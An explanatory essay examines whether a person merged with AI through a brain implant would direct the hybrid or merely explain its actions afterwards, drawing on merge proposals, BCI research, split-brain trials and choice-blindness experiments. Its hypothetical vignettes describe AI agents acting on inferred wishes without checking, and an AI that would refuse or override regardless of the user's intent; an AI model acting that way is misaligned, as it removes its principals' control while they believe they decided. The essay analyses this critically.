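# Would a human merged with AI steer it or only narrate what it does?

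## What merging with AI means and how steering differs from narrating

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads brain activity to control a machine, stimulates the brain, or does both. Nearly all BCIs in use today are medical devices for people with paralysis, lost speech or movement disorders. Some technologists propose merging with AI, or "the merge", a close, lasting connection between a brain and an AI system in which the two act as one agent. Several of them recommend it as a way for people to keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Whether it could do that depends on whether the speaking, reasoning part of the person would direct the actions of the hybrid, the combined system of the person and the AI, or only explain them afterwards.

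Suppose a manager some years from now has an implant that links her to an AI agent. A supplier's offer arrives while she is making breakfast. The AI detects slight unease in her brain activity and sends a polite refusal before she has read past the first paragraph. Later a colleague asks why the company turned the offer down. "I decided that," she says. "The delivery dates were too loose." She is sincere, and the dates were loose, but her answer fits two explanations. Her view of the offer may have caused the refusal, in which case the AI would have accepted if she had liked it. Or the AI would have refused whatever she thought, and she came up with a reason afterward. She may be unable to tell by introspection which is true. Neurologists and psychologists have found that people can explain in good faith actions and choices that were not their own, so her confidence does not show that she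 caused the refusal.

People who build these devices already describe such scenes with enthusiasm. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines a working morning in 2027 at Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain signals into text without surgery. Someone wearing a headband looks over plots made by an AI agent and feels confused by the labels and annoyed by the prose. Conduit's model turns these vague reactions into full written instructions, partly by predicting what such a person might say, and sends them every ten seconds without checking with the wearer first. Later, while making coffee, the wearer briefly thinks about tomorrow's lunch with a candidate. The agent infers that an updated plot might be useful for the conversation and starts making one. Bashkansky calls such vignettes "optimistic but highly plausible".

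### The merger proposals

The best-known case for merging is Elon Musk's. Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, and *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a post by Tim Urban on the blog Wait But Why, set out his reasoning at length the following year. Musk expected AI to surpass people by a wide margin, after which a small group might monopolise it or nobody might control it. He thought that the more separate AI is from people, "the more likely it is to turn on us". In his view, people who stayed separate could at best hope to live like house cats, while those who merged would have no separate AI to fear, because the AI "would be you". He saw the low bandwidth between brains and computers as the obstacle to merging. He argued that if AI were linked to the will of a large number of people, the outcome would be one they wanted, "because it would be a function of their will".

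Urban described the AI as a third layer of the brain, alongside the limbic system, which he associates with urges and feelings, and the cortex, which he associates with reasoning. He pointed out that people say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". In the same way, when the AI solved a problem, its user would say "Aha! I got it", and a disagreement with the AI would feel like an argument with oneself. Urban and the technologist Ramez Naam also worked through four levels of access to online knowledge. At the third level, a person who wants a fact simply has it and cannot tell whether it came from memory or from the cloud. Urban admitted that he struggled to hold on to the idea that the AI would be him. It seemed obvious one evening, but the next day the AI again seemed like something he would be talking to.

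Musk's remark about will is a claim about causes, that what people want would determine what the AI does. "Aha! I got it" is a claim about how merging would feel, and in Urban's example the AI has found the answer. The two claims are easy to confuse, but a person could have exactly that feeling even if what they wanted did not determine what the AI did.

Musk's favourite comparison leaves open whether the person would steer the AI. He said that the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex now relates to the limbic system. Taken literally, this puts the reasoning part of the person in the limbic system's place, as the older layer whose urges a cleverer layer sometimes serves and sometimes overrules. Urban illustrates how the existing layers interact with a man who means to work but wants to procrastinate, a conflict that either side can win.

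Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, reached a similar recommendation from a bleaker starting point. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". He thought it could involve electrodes or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. He also thought the process had already begun: "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when". Although Altman was arguing for merging, he described the machine as doing much of the steering in the part that had already happened.

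The idea has come back strongly since 2025. In an essay that year, Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). In January 2026 he and five co-founders launched Merge Labs, a research company with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI and others. Co-founder Alex Blania said in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that a device linking people to very capable AI is "equally important as AGI itself" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says it expects such interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" and cope with "limited and noisy signals". The AI would therefore help work out what the user intends, as well as help carry it out.

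At the TED conference in April 2026, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix compared merging with AI to the moment two billion years ago when one cell took in another and complex life began. "If we stay separate, AI is not a tool. It's a replacement," he said, according to TED's *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026). In the talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, Phoenix advised people to "eat the AI". He predicted, in remarks from the talk that the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reprinted, that people will resist a brain chip for a while, as they did the smartphone, and then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". In September the futurist Ray Kurzweil, a long-standing advocate of merging, became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that hopes to get nanoparticles into the brain through the nose, as Oreskovic reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining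 a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

Some people use "merging" to cover more than implants. A 2024 essay on the policy blog Hyperdimensional treats the merge as a spectrum that already includes noise-filtering earphones and whose next steps may need no surgery. The question of who steers arises across that spectrum and is most acute when the device has direct access to the brain.

### What implants can do in late 2026

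That access can be read access, which lets a device record brain activity, or write access, which lets it change that activity. Most devices in the news have read access, and most of them record from the motor cortex, which sends out commands for movement. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay hosted by MIT, describes one speech implant. Electrodes record 192 channels of activity and count neuron firings in 50-millisecond slices. A neural network converts the counts into probabilities for each speech sound, and a language model assembles the likeliest sentence. That system produced 62 words a minute and got about a quarter of them wrong. More recent results are much better. A man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, has used an implant from the University of California, Davis, on his own every day for two years with 99% accuracy, according to Constantin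 (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*.

Reading from the motor cortex matters for control because the user is already trying to say or do something, and the decoder passes the attempt along. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes such a decoder as "restoring a broken wire between intention and action".

The technology for writing to the brain is older and coarser than the technology for reading from it. In *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*, Hodak cites cochlear implants, which give deaf people hearing, and a retinal implant with which patients who could read none of an eye chart can now read all of it. Other devices both read and stimulate the brain without involving the user's intentions. In adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, an implant tracks a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second in a structure deep in the brain and adjusts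 its stimulation within about ten milliseconds. The patient does not and could not request each adjustment. Researchers are trying the same approach for depression, and *Superintelligence, Superintimate* notes that it already alters the activity of mood circuits in real time.

Neuralink's brain implant is still investigational, but it is moving towards the market. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration let the company begin a pivotal trial, the late stage whose results it can use to seek approval for sale. Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants, and people with ALS may be eligible for the new study, as Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active trials for controlling a computer or robotic arm and for decoding words, and an upcoming trial for restoring sight.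 On 17 November the company also received a patent for a device that would both read from the brain and write to it. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), surgeons would lay lab-grown neurons on the surface of the brain, where they would grow into the tissue. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons, and light would write to them. The patent is not evidence that the device works in people.

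The trials above are a long way from a merger. None of them writes a reason or a plan into anyone's head. According to Core Memory, today's implants usually sit in one area and reach only a few millimetres down. Merge Labs wants to reach nearly the whole brain by combining ultrasound with proteins that would make neurons easier to detect, but nobody yet has a gene therapy that could spread the proteins widely enough. Blania himself expects the work to take many years. In 2017 Musk told Urban that people without disabilities might be using the technology in eight to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest, depending on regulators and on how well it worked for patients. Naam guessed fifty years at the time. Neuralink's trials still recruit only people with serious impairments.

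### A test for steering

A person steers an action if their intention causes it. We can test this by asking what the hybrid would have done if the person had intended something else, with the situation and the AI unchanged. If it would have done something different that fitted the new intention, the person steered. For example, the manager steered the refusal if the AI would have accepted the supplier's offer had she meant to accept it. If the AI would have refused anyway, she did not steer it, even if her point about the delivery dates was good.

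A person narrates when they explain an action as their own without having caused it. They believe the explanation, so they aren't lying. People who steer also explain their actions, often in the same words, so an explanation alone doesn't show that someone is narrating.

The test can give different answers for different features of one action. In Bashkansky's scene, the wearer's annoyance identified the paragraph that needed rewriting, but Conduit's model chose the remedy, down to naming a particular rewriting tool. The wearer plausibly steered the choice of paragraph but not the choice of remedy, and "I decided that" doesn't distinguish between them.

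Cases where the person and the AI agree are harder. Suppose the manager's intention did set off the refusal, but the AI would have overridden her if she had tried to accept. In a fair sense, she caused the refusal, but she still doesn't count as steering under the test. Where control is the issue, that seems right to me as a judgment about her power, not anyone's sincerity, because someone who gets her way only when the AI would have done the same thing anyway has no control over it.

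A long record of a hybrid doing what its user intended is therefore weak evidence of steering, unless the record includes occasions when the user and the AI would have chosen different actions.

The test also takes the person's intention as given, which is a large assumption if a device can write to the brain. Urban worried that a hacker might use a brain interface to change someone's vote, "and you wouldn't know it ever happened". The victim would still pass the test, since a different intention would have produced a different vote. When a device can write, we therefore also need to ask whether the person would have formed a different intention if the device had sent different signals. If so, the device may be steering the person, even if the person's intention determines the action.

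Whether someone feels in control is a separate matter, and crossing it with the test gives four cases.

| Does the person steer? | Does the person feel in control? | Everyday example | In a hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A driver turns the wheel and the car goes left. | The user means to open a file and the AI opens it. It would have left the file shut if the user had meant to leave it. |
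| Yes | No | A hotel guest turns the shower tap, feels no change for half a minute and decides that the tap does nothing. The tap is what warms the water. | The AI carries out the user's wish so late that the user takes the result for the machine's own doing. |
| No | Yes | A pedestrian presses the button at a crossing where the lights run on a fixed timer, and takes the credit when they change. | The AI would have refused the offer whatever the manager thought. She says "I decided that". |
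| No | No | A passenger watches the bus turn a corner. | The AI acts against the user's intention and the user notices. |

The pedestrian becomes a narrator when they tell a friend, "I got the lights to change." The case is awkward because the driver and the pedestrian feel much the same and would talk in much the same way. Musk's promise of a layer that "feels like it's part of you" concerns only the feeling. An engineer could produce that feeling without giving users any more influence. Users who had been like bus passengers would then be like pedestrians at a timed crossing. That is arguably a step backwards, because a bus passenger knows that someone else is driving and can ring the bell to get off.

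### The verbal self and the rest of the person

So far "the person" has meant a single thing, but a person may have more than one part. The verbal self is the part that puts intentions and reasons into words, and people often act before it does so. A driver who sees a child run into the road brakes first and can say why only afterwards. The driver still did the steering, even though the explanation came after the action.

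A BCI might respond to these wordless parts of the brain as readily as to anything the user would say. In Bashkansky's scene, the wearer's confusion about a plot triggers a request to relabel the legend, though the wearer never thinks those words. If the plot had been clear, there would have been no request, so something in the wearer's brain made the difference. If that confusion amounts to wanting clearer labels, then the whole person steered, and a verbal self that later says "I asked for new labels" is narrating. In the coffee episode, a passing thought about lunch sets off work on a plot. The wearer has no intention about the plot, in words or otherwise, so their brain activity triggers the work without any part of them steering it.

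So a hybrid needs to be tested twice, once by changing what the person would say they intend and once by changing what they want but have not put into words. If an action fails both tests, it is the AI's. If it passes only the second, it belongs to the person in some sense, but the part of the person that answers questions about it did not direct it.

A supporter of merging could object that the AI is part of the person, as the limbic system is, so whatever the AI starts, the person starts. If people adopted that way of speaking, "I decided that" would be true of everything the hybrid did, including things that no part of the brain could have altered. The claim that merging keeps humans in control would then be true by definition, and so not very informative. Musk's claim that the outcome would be a function of human will is stronger, because it is true only if the biological person makes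 a difference to the outcome.

If only the wordless parts of a person affect what the hybrid does, it is less clear how reassuring that should be. Altman admitted to having "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do". Something in him presumably kept the feed going, since he would have left if it had bored him. The intentions he would have stated did not stop it until he made a real effort. A hybrid could work like that on a larger scale, responding to appetite and habit while the verbal self gives a respectable account of the results.

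The AI could also take over some of the verbal self's work. The Hyperdimensional essay suggests that a system with enough brain data might put a user's desires into words better than the user can. If it did, the user would read the statement, find it convincing and agree, but that agreement alone wouldn't tell an outsider whether the user had the desire before reading about it.

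## Split-brain patients: explaining actions the speaking hemisphere did not start

An outsider can check someone's explanation of an action only by learning the cause from another source, which is seldom possible in everyday life. It is possible in experiments on split-brain patients, who have had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres as a treatment for epilepsy. The experimenter shows a picture or an instruction to the hemisphere that cannot speak, watches what the patient does, and then asks why. The experimenter knows what caused the action, but the answer comes from the other hemisphere, which often lacks that information.

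### The surgery and the crossed wiring

The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million fibres, is the main connection between the brain's hemispheres. In a callosotomy, surgeons cut some or all of it to treat epilepsy that drugs do not control. In some patients they have also cut smaller connections nearby. They leave intact the deep brain structures connected to both hemispheres, so the two sides remain partly connected.

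Early patients seemed remarkably unaffected once they had recovered, and Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at Caltech, began to wonder what the callosum was for. He started with cats and monkeys. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* describes how Sperry's team also cut the crossing point of the animals' optic nerves, so that each eye supplied only one hemisphere. In the 1960s he and his student Michael Gazzaniga turned to human patients. They left the optic nerves intact and relied on the body's normal nerve connections.

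Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand and receives touch from it. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports an example from Michael Miller, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. If a split-brain patient with closed eyes holds a comb in the right hand, the touch signals go to the left hemisphere, which also produces speech in most people, and the patient can name the comb. If the comb is in the left hand, the patient cannot name it but, when told "just use it", will run it through their hair.

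Vision crosses over too. Both eyes send what lies to the left of the point a person is looking at to the right hemisphere, and what lies to the right of it to the left hemisphere. Normally people move their eyes, so each hemisphere soon receives the whole scene. Experimenters prevent this by showing an image too briefly for the eyes to reach it. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes a set-up in which the patient sat about a metre from a screen and stared at a dot. A slide projector with an electronic shutter then showed a word or picture to one side of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds.

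In an intact brain, the corpus callosum would pass the picture to the other hemisphere almost at once. After a complete callosotomy, patients who are briefly shown a picture on the left typically say they saw nothing, yet they can pick out the matching object with their left hand. A well-known patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. Nothing he said about the drawing suggested that he knew why he had made it.

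### The shovel and the chicken shed

In the most famous of these trials, in the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested P.S., a boy whose surgeons had cut his whole corpus callosum in January 1976. They showed him a chicken's claw on the right, which reached his left hemisphere, and at the same time a snowy scene on the left, which reached his right hemisphere. His task was to point to other pictures, laid out in front of him, that went with what he had seen.

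A split-brain patient pointed to a chicken with his right hand, to match a picture of a claw, and to a shovel with his left, to match a picture of snow. The experimenters asked him why he had picked those two. The picture of snow had never reached his speaking hemisphere, which therefore lacked the information needed to explain the shovel. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that he began "Oh, that's simple", then explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

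Half of that answer was correct. The claw was why his right hand chose the chicken, but the shed had nothing to do with why his left hand chose the shovel. He gave both reasons with the same assurance. P.S. had agreed to point, so the pointing itself was his own action. Only the left hand's choice of card had a cause he could not put into words. If his right hemisphere had been shown a beach, his left hand would presumably have chosen a different card, and he might well have given a reason for that one too.

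In other trials the experimenters flashed an instruction instead of a picture. Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, a psychology textbook chapter, describes a patient who gets up and starts walking when the word "Walk" is flashed to his right hemisphere. Asked why, he says, "I'm going into the house to get a Coke." When the word is "laugh", the patient laughs and, when asked about it, says the experimenters are funny. Either answer would be a good reason for the same behaviour in anyone else, and an observer who had not seen the screen would have no grounds for doubting it.

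Discover's *The last of the split brain patients* describes one of Gazzaniga's favourite examples. He flashed "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and the patient's right hand drew a smiling face. When asked why, the patient replied by asking who would want a sad face around. The example is less straightforward than it looks, because the left hemisphere, which mostly controls the right hand, had received only "face". The smile must have got into the drawing by some other route.

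In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) asked a patient called TJ to copy patterns with coloured blocks, a task at which the right hemisphere is usually better. With her right hand, TJ could not even arrange four blocks in a square and kept making a three-by-one shape. She said something was wrong with her vision. Then she switched to her left hand and quickly built most of the patterns, so her eyesight was evidently good enough. Like P.S., who was explaining a choice, TJ explained her failure with a plausible cause in place of one she had no access to. The researchers stopped the right-hand test after two attempts to spare her frustration, and they call the observation anecdotal.

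### Gazzaniga's interpreter

Gazzaniga attributes such answers to what he calls the interpreter, a left-hemisphere process that makes up explanations for behaviour from whatever information it receives. He thinks it operates in everyone, and that the surgery exposed it by cutting it off from some of the facts. In Macmillan's summary of his conclusion, the brain often runs on autopilot, so that "it acts first and then explains itself".

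That conclusion goes well beyond the trials, which show that a patient may immediately give a false reason for an action, and believe it, when the cause never reaches the speaking hemisphere. They do not show that people make up reasons when the cause is available. P.S. knew about the claw, and what he said about the chicken was true. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* interprets the trial as evidence that the left hemisphere produces explanations when it is uncertain. If so, the interpreter fills gaps in what it knows, and how much a person invents depends on how many gaps there are. Intact brains have gaps too, since people who have never had the surgery also make up reasons, but the split-brain trials do not show how many.

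The evidence also comes from very few people. According to Discover, most of the research is based on a dozen or so patients. University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) quotes the psychologist Yair Pinto as saying that they are "rapidly decreasing in numbers", because surgeons now rarely cut the whole callosum. P.S. was also far from typical. LeDoux and colleagues reported that his right hemisphere had more language than that of any other split-brain patient, and warned that his case showed what can exist, not what normally does. A patient can act on a flashed command only if the right hemisphere can read it, and some of the patients Bekir and colleagues tested had trouble even with spoken commands. When told to make gestures such as a thumbs-up with her left hand, TJ got 4 out of 12 right, but she got all nine right when she could see the experimenter's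 hand and copy it.

Not every patient invented an explanation. In another test, experimenters flashed a picture of a spoon to the right hemisphere, and patients then used the left hand to find the spoon by touch among hidden objects. Macmillan Learning (2024) says that a patient told the choice was correct might ask, "How could I possibly pick out the correct object" without knowing what had been on the screen. P.S. did not give this honest response. We can't tell from the famous quoted answers how often patients in the same position said that they didn't know.

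LeDoux and colleagues could ask P.S.'s right hemisphere questions because it was unusual. They read a question aloud with the key word missing, flashed that word on the left of the screen, and gave the boy Scrabble letters to spell his answer. He spelled "Paul" when they asked who he was, and "automobile race" when they asked what job he would choose. When they asked about the job in the ordinary way soon afterwards, he said, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess", as he often had before. After each flashed question, he could not name the word he had just responded to.

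P.S.'s left hand was controlled by his own right hemisphere, which could recognise his name and had preferences of a sort, including some he never voiced. By the two tests for a hybrid, changing what he would say he intended would not have changed his choice of the shovel, but changing something else in his brain would have. In that sense, the boy as a whole chose the shovel, even though the part of him that talked about the choice did not make it.

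### How cut off is the speaking hemisphere?

All this assumes that information sent to the right hemisphere stays there. If it usually reaches the left hemisphere too, patients have less need to invent reasons, and the condition seen in the classic trials is rarer than the textbooks suggest.

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, challenged the assumption by testing two patients in whom scans had confirmed a complete cut. The patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But when something appeared on only one side, they knew it was there and reported its position, orientation and identity well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with either hand or in words. The same held on trials where they said they were confident, so lucky guessing seems an unlikely explanation. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery splits perception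 but leaves a single conscious person. In their 2023 follow-up, *Visual integration across fixation*, one patient no longer combined the two halves of a scene automatically but could still do so deliberately, and was unaware of the loss.

Gazzaniga's group had another explanation, cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere makes a small movement or other signal and the other picks it up. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, suggest that slight movements of the eyes or face could carry the position of an object without an observer noticing. Their best evidence concerns a patient called LB, whom Gazzaniga and Hillyard tested in 1971. When a number from 2 to 9 appeared on his left, LB could say which it was, but he took longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". With only two possible numbers, LB and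 another patient, CC, were 200 to 300 milliseconds slower when the number was on the left than when it was on the right.

In a game of twenty questions, Joe's two hemispheres seemed to communicate through his left hand. The experimenters flashed a digit on his left. He then guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down for a higher or lower number, until he said the right one. This looks like two people playing, but de Haan, Corballis and colleagues point out in *Split-Brain* (2020) that Joe may have known the answer all along and had trouble finding the word for it.

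Pinto's group objected that cross-cueing ought to take time, yet the patient in their experiments responded about equally fast with either hand. Volz and colleagues replied that someone who has lived without a callosum for years will have become very quick at cross-cueing. Either hemisphere can also control either arm in simple pointing tasks, so the hemispheres may not need to exchange a message. Volz and colleagues also criticized Pinto's group for not reporting how long the spoken answers took, since a delay would show there.

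The kind of information that crosses between the hemispheres matters most for the interpreter. De Haan and colleagues, including Pinto and Volz, agree that patients can detect a flash anywhere in view and report where it was, even in words. Patients can also tell whether two lines, one on each side, would meet if extended, and whether two dots in succession look like one dot moving. Most cannot compare shapes or objects on opposite sides of their view, and they are much better at naming pictures on the right. Volz and colleagues give the example of JW, who received "hot" in one hemisphere and "dog" in the other. His left hand drew a fire with a dog on top of it, but never a sausage in a bun.

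The information that something appeared on the left therefore crosses between the hemispheres more easily than the information that it was snow, but the snow was the reason for choosing the shovel. A patient could know that something had appeared on the left, and so that their explanation might be incomplete, without knowing what had appeared. De Haan and colleagues suggest that early patients who said they had seen "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw. If P.S. was in that position, he had reason to be less certain than "that's simple" suggests.

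Bekir and colleagues have since tested a new group of patients, three with a complete cut and one, BT, whose surgeon had to stop early. The table gives their scores on tasks that required information to cross from one side of the brain to the other.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Months since surgery | Counted fingers shown on the left | Matched a touch on one hand to the other hand | Named objects held in the left hand |
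|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR | Fully cut | 6 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 26 | No result | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 34 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 70, then about 87 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |

All four patients did well when no information had to cross between the hemispheres. TJ, for instance, correctly located a touch within the same hand in all 26 trials. Yet when the researchers put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she insisted that she felt nothing. The touch test had shown that her hand was not numb, but the sensation wasn't available for her to talk about.

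Bekir and colleagues take these results as support for the classical picture and find no sign of the unity that Pinto's group described. The numbers are small, and NR's three out of five does not show a complete disconnection. The two sets of results may also be compatible. The three patients with a complete cut had had surgery within the previous three years, whereas those in *Split brain* had had it decades before. According to Discover, Pinto's group allowed that such patients might in time develop ways to reconnect the two sides. If so, the speaking hemisphere may gradually regain some contact with the other, through deep pathways, cueing or both.

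BT's case shows how little connection the hemispheres can need to work together. According to Fernandez, his surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped when a nearby artery became congested. About a centimetre remained at the back, in a part that anatomists associate mainly with vision, so the researchers expected BT to do well on the visual tests and fail the others, but he passed them all. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned patients from the same group and found that those with some callosum left kept widespread coordination between the hemispheres, even if only that centimetre remained. In the fully cut patients, coordination broke down across much of the brain, though a later abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports that some networks for sensation and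 movement seemed to stay linked.

BT is one person, and nobody ran these tests on him in the first years after surgery. He may never have had the symptoms, or his brain may have rerouted communication between the hemispheres over time. Miller suspects rerouting and thinks most of it happens in the first year. Either way, the speaking hemisphere's access to the rest of BT's brain did not shrink in proportion to the fibres lost. He could say what his left hand was holding, so he did not have to guess. But the tests measured only what crossed between his hemispheres, so they don't show whether he gave true reasons for what he did.

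The question that has attracted the most attention is whether a split-brain patient is one conscious subject or two. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) notes that each hemisphere is the source of its own perceptual information, memories and intentions. Volz and colleagues infer a separate stream of consciousness in the right hemisphere, partly because patients can match pictures they cannot name to related ideas. De Haan and colleagues, who include supporters of both views, say the evidence cannot yet settle the question. They suggest that consciousness may stay whole while the ability to report on it is divided.

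The case against P.S.'s explanation holds whether there were two subjects or one. If there were two, one chose the shovel and the other explained the choice. If there was only one, he chose the shovel because of the snow and then gave the wrong reason. In that case he could claim to have steered, but his explanation would be no better a guide to how he had done it.

### When patients disown the action

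P.S. accepted his left hand's choice as his own, but some patients disown what a hand does. In alien hand syndrome, a hand makes movements that the person did not intend and cannot easily stop. In 1908, the neurologist Kurt Goldstein described a woman whose left hand grabbed her by the throat. She could pull it away only with great effort. In split-brain patients, the problem occurs mainly soon after surgery and usually passes. Typical reports describe one hand unbuttoning a shirt while the other buttons it, or a hand reaching for clothes that the patient does not want to wear.

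According to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, patients in this state still identify with one body and regard the hand as misbehaving. They know what they meant to do, and the hand is doing something different. They do not tend to say that somebody else is inside them.

The psychologist Rhawn Joseph described a split-brain patient who held a piece of wire screen in his left hand and sandpaper in his right, both out of sight. When he had to show what his left hand had felt, it pointed correctly to the wire screen, but his right hand tried to drag it towards the sandpaper. "That's wrong!" he said, and then, "I hate this hand." He rejected a correct answer because the information about what his left hand had felt had not reached the hemisphere he was speaking from.

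P.S. and Joseph's patient each watched his left hand do something sensible for a reason he could not state. P.S. explained the action and Joseph's patient cursed it, so where the action came from cannot account for their different reactions.

The patient's existing intentions or beliefs are a more likely explanation. P.S. had no view about which card his left hand should choose, so the shovel contradicted nothing, and a chicken shed was an easy reason to give. The experimenters also worded their question as if he had chosen it. Joseph's patient had felt sandpaper and had a definite answer in mind, which his left hand was openly contradicting. The patient with the spoon was in between. He had no wish to avoid the spoon, but he was puzzled because he had chosen correctly when, as far as he could tell, he didn't know what he had seen.

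This would mean that people disown an action when it clashes with something they already intend or believe, and otherwise look for a reason. The inference rests on a handful of cases that differ in many other ways. For example, P.S. gave his answer well after his operation, while alien hands mostly trouble patients in the early weeks. Conflict between hemispheres also cannot explain every alien hand. The syndrome can follow strokes and tumours and occurs in Alzheimer's disease, and in some patients the hand drifts upwards for no apparent purpose. The philosopher Gonzalo Munévar has argued that the surgery may disrupt a brain area that normally suppresses unused plans for movement, so that patients carry out two plans at once.

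If the inference is roughly right, a person will notice a loss of control only when the results are unwelcome or surprising. Actions that fit what they were already doing will seem like their own, and the same would be true for a hybrid whose AI seldom acted against its user's stated aims. A lack of complaints would then be weak evidence about who was steering, though complaints are not proof of error either, as the wire screen shows.

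### Who is in charge for the rest of the day

The trials don't show that a split-brain patient's speaking hemisphere only makes up explanations for what the patient does. Each trial lasts a few seconds, and the experimenter arranges it so that the speaking hemisphere has no access to the cause of the action. In ordinary life, patients look around and handle things with both hands. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* lists this kind of compensation among the core features of the condition, and says that in most everyday situations both hemispheres end up with the same information.

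In a Caltech thesis, Levy (1970) compared the hemispheres of split-brain patients on a range of tests and inferred that the speaking hemisphere controlled the body most of the time. It could do so because it had at least crude information about the side of the scene that the other hemisphere handled. The right hemisphere showed some ability to use language, but the left prevented it from doing so on many trials.

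De Haan and colleagues say that nobody has systematically observed in much detail how split-brain patients behave outside experiments. Patients say that they feel the same as before the surgery, and to friends and family they seem like one ordinary person. This could be because the speaking hemisphere directs nearly everything they do, or because the right hemisphere starts many of their actions and the patients explain them so naturally that no one thinks to ask.

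If the two hemispheres agreed, it would be hard to tell whether the speaking hemisphere had started an action or only explained it. LeDoux and colleagues had P.S. rate how much he liked 16 words, such as "school", "Mom" and "police", by pointing to a scale. They flashed each word to one hemisphere at a time until both had rated the whole list, and the two hemispheres gave identical ratings to 12 of the 16 words.

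P.S. had rated another list about a month earlier, and his right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative than his left's. The researchers noticed that he was calm and likeable on the day the ratings matched, and aggressive and hard to manage on the day they differed. With one patient and two sessions, that could easily be coincidence. But days when the ratings differ are the ones that would help to show which hemisphere was in control.

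De Haan and colleagues propose a more direct way to find out whether the hemispheres choose separately. A patient would pick one of four options and signal the choice by imagining something specific, such as an activity, while a scanner read each hemisphere's answer. If the answers regularly differed, the hemispheres would be choosing separately. To learn which hemisphere then moved the hands, researchers would also have to record what the patient did next.

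## Choice blindness and confabulation: giving reasons for choices one did not make

P.S. could not give the true reason for choosing the shovel because surgery had disconnected his speaking hemisphere from the one that saw the picture of snow. Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, psychologists at Lund University in Sweden, tested whether people with intact brains explain their choices more accurately. They let people choose between two things, secretly replaced the chosen one with the rejected one, and asked for their reasons. Many people did not notice the swap, a failure that Johansson and Hall call choice blindness.

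### The face experiment

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards, waited for the participant to point to one, then laid both face down and slid the chosen card across the table. On six of the 15 trials, he then asked the participant to pick up the card and explain the choice.

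For three of the six pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each visible one, showing the other face. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve. The face was out of sight for about two seconds. The participant then held a picture of the woman they had just turned down and tried to explain why they preferred her.

The analysis excluded two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, leaving 118 participants and 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of the swaps (13%) on the spot. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, then explained the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed pick out the swapped pictures. Even with generous counting, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps in total. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more often than those with two or five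 seconds. It made no difference whether the two faces were fairly similar or quite unlike.

Before explaining the trick, the experimenters asked people who had voiced no suspicion whether they would notice such a swap in a hypothetical experiment. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% thought they would.

Johansson and colleagues then compared the reasons people gave for swapped and real choices. Raters who did not know which was which scored the reasons for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference. After a swap, people were no more likely to be lost for words, and their answers were about as long as those for real choices. They questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of the answers about swapped faces.

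Some answers could only have been about the face in the participant's hand, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had chosen a blonde. Others could only have been about the face originally chosen, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile. Participants who gave this second kind of answer were still reporting part of their real reason. Many answers could have fitted either woman.

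People give very similar reasons for choices they made and choices they did not make. This similarity does not establish the extreme view that people also make up the reasons for their real choices, a possibility Johansson and colleagues raise without adopting. It suggests that researchers can't reliably tell made-up reasons from accurate ones by reading them, but it doesn't show how many reasons for real choices are made up. To find that out, researchers have to learn what actually caused those choices.

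The swapped trials fail the test for steering even though the participant's choice affected the outcome. A participant who had pointed to the other face would have received a different card, but it would again have been the one they had rejected, so the outcome never matched the intention.

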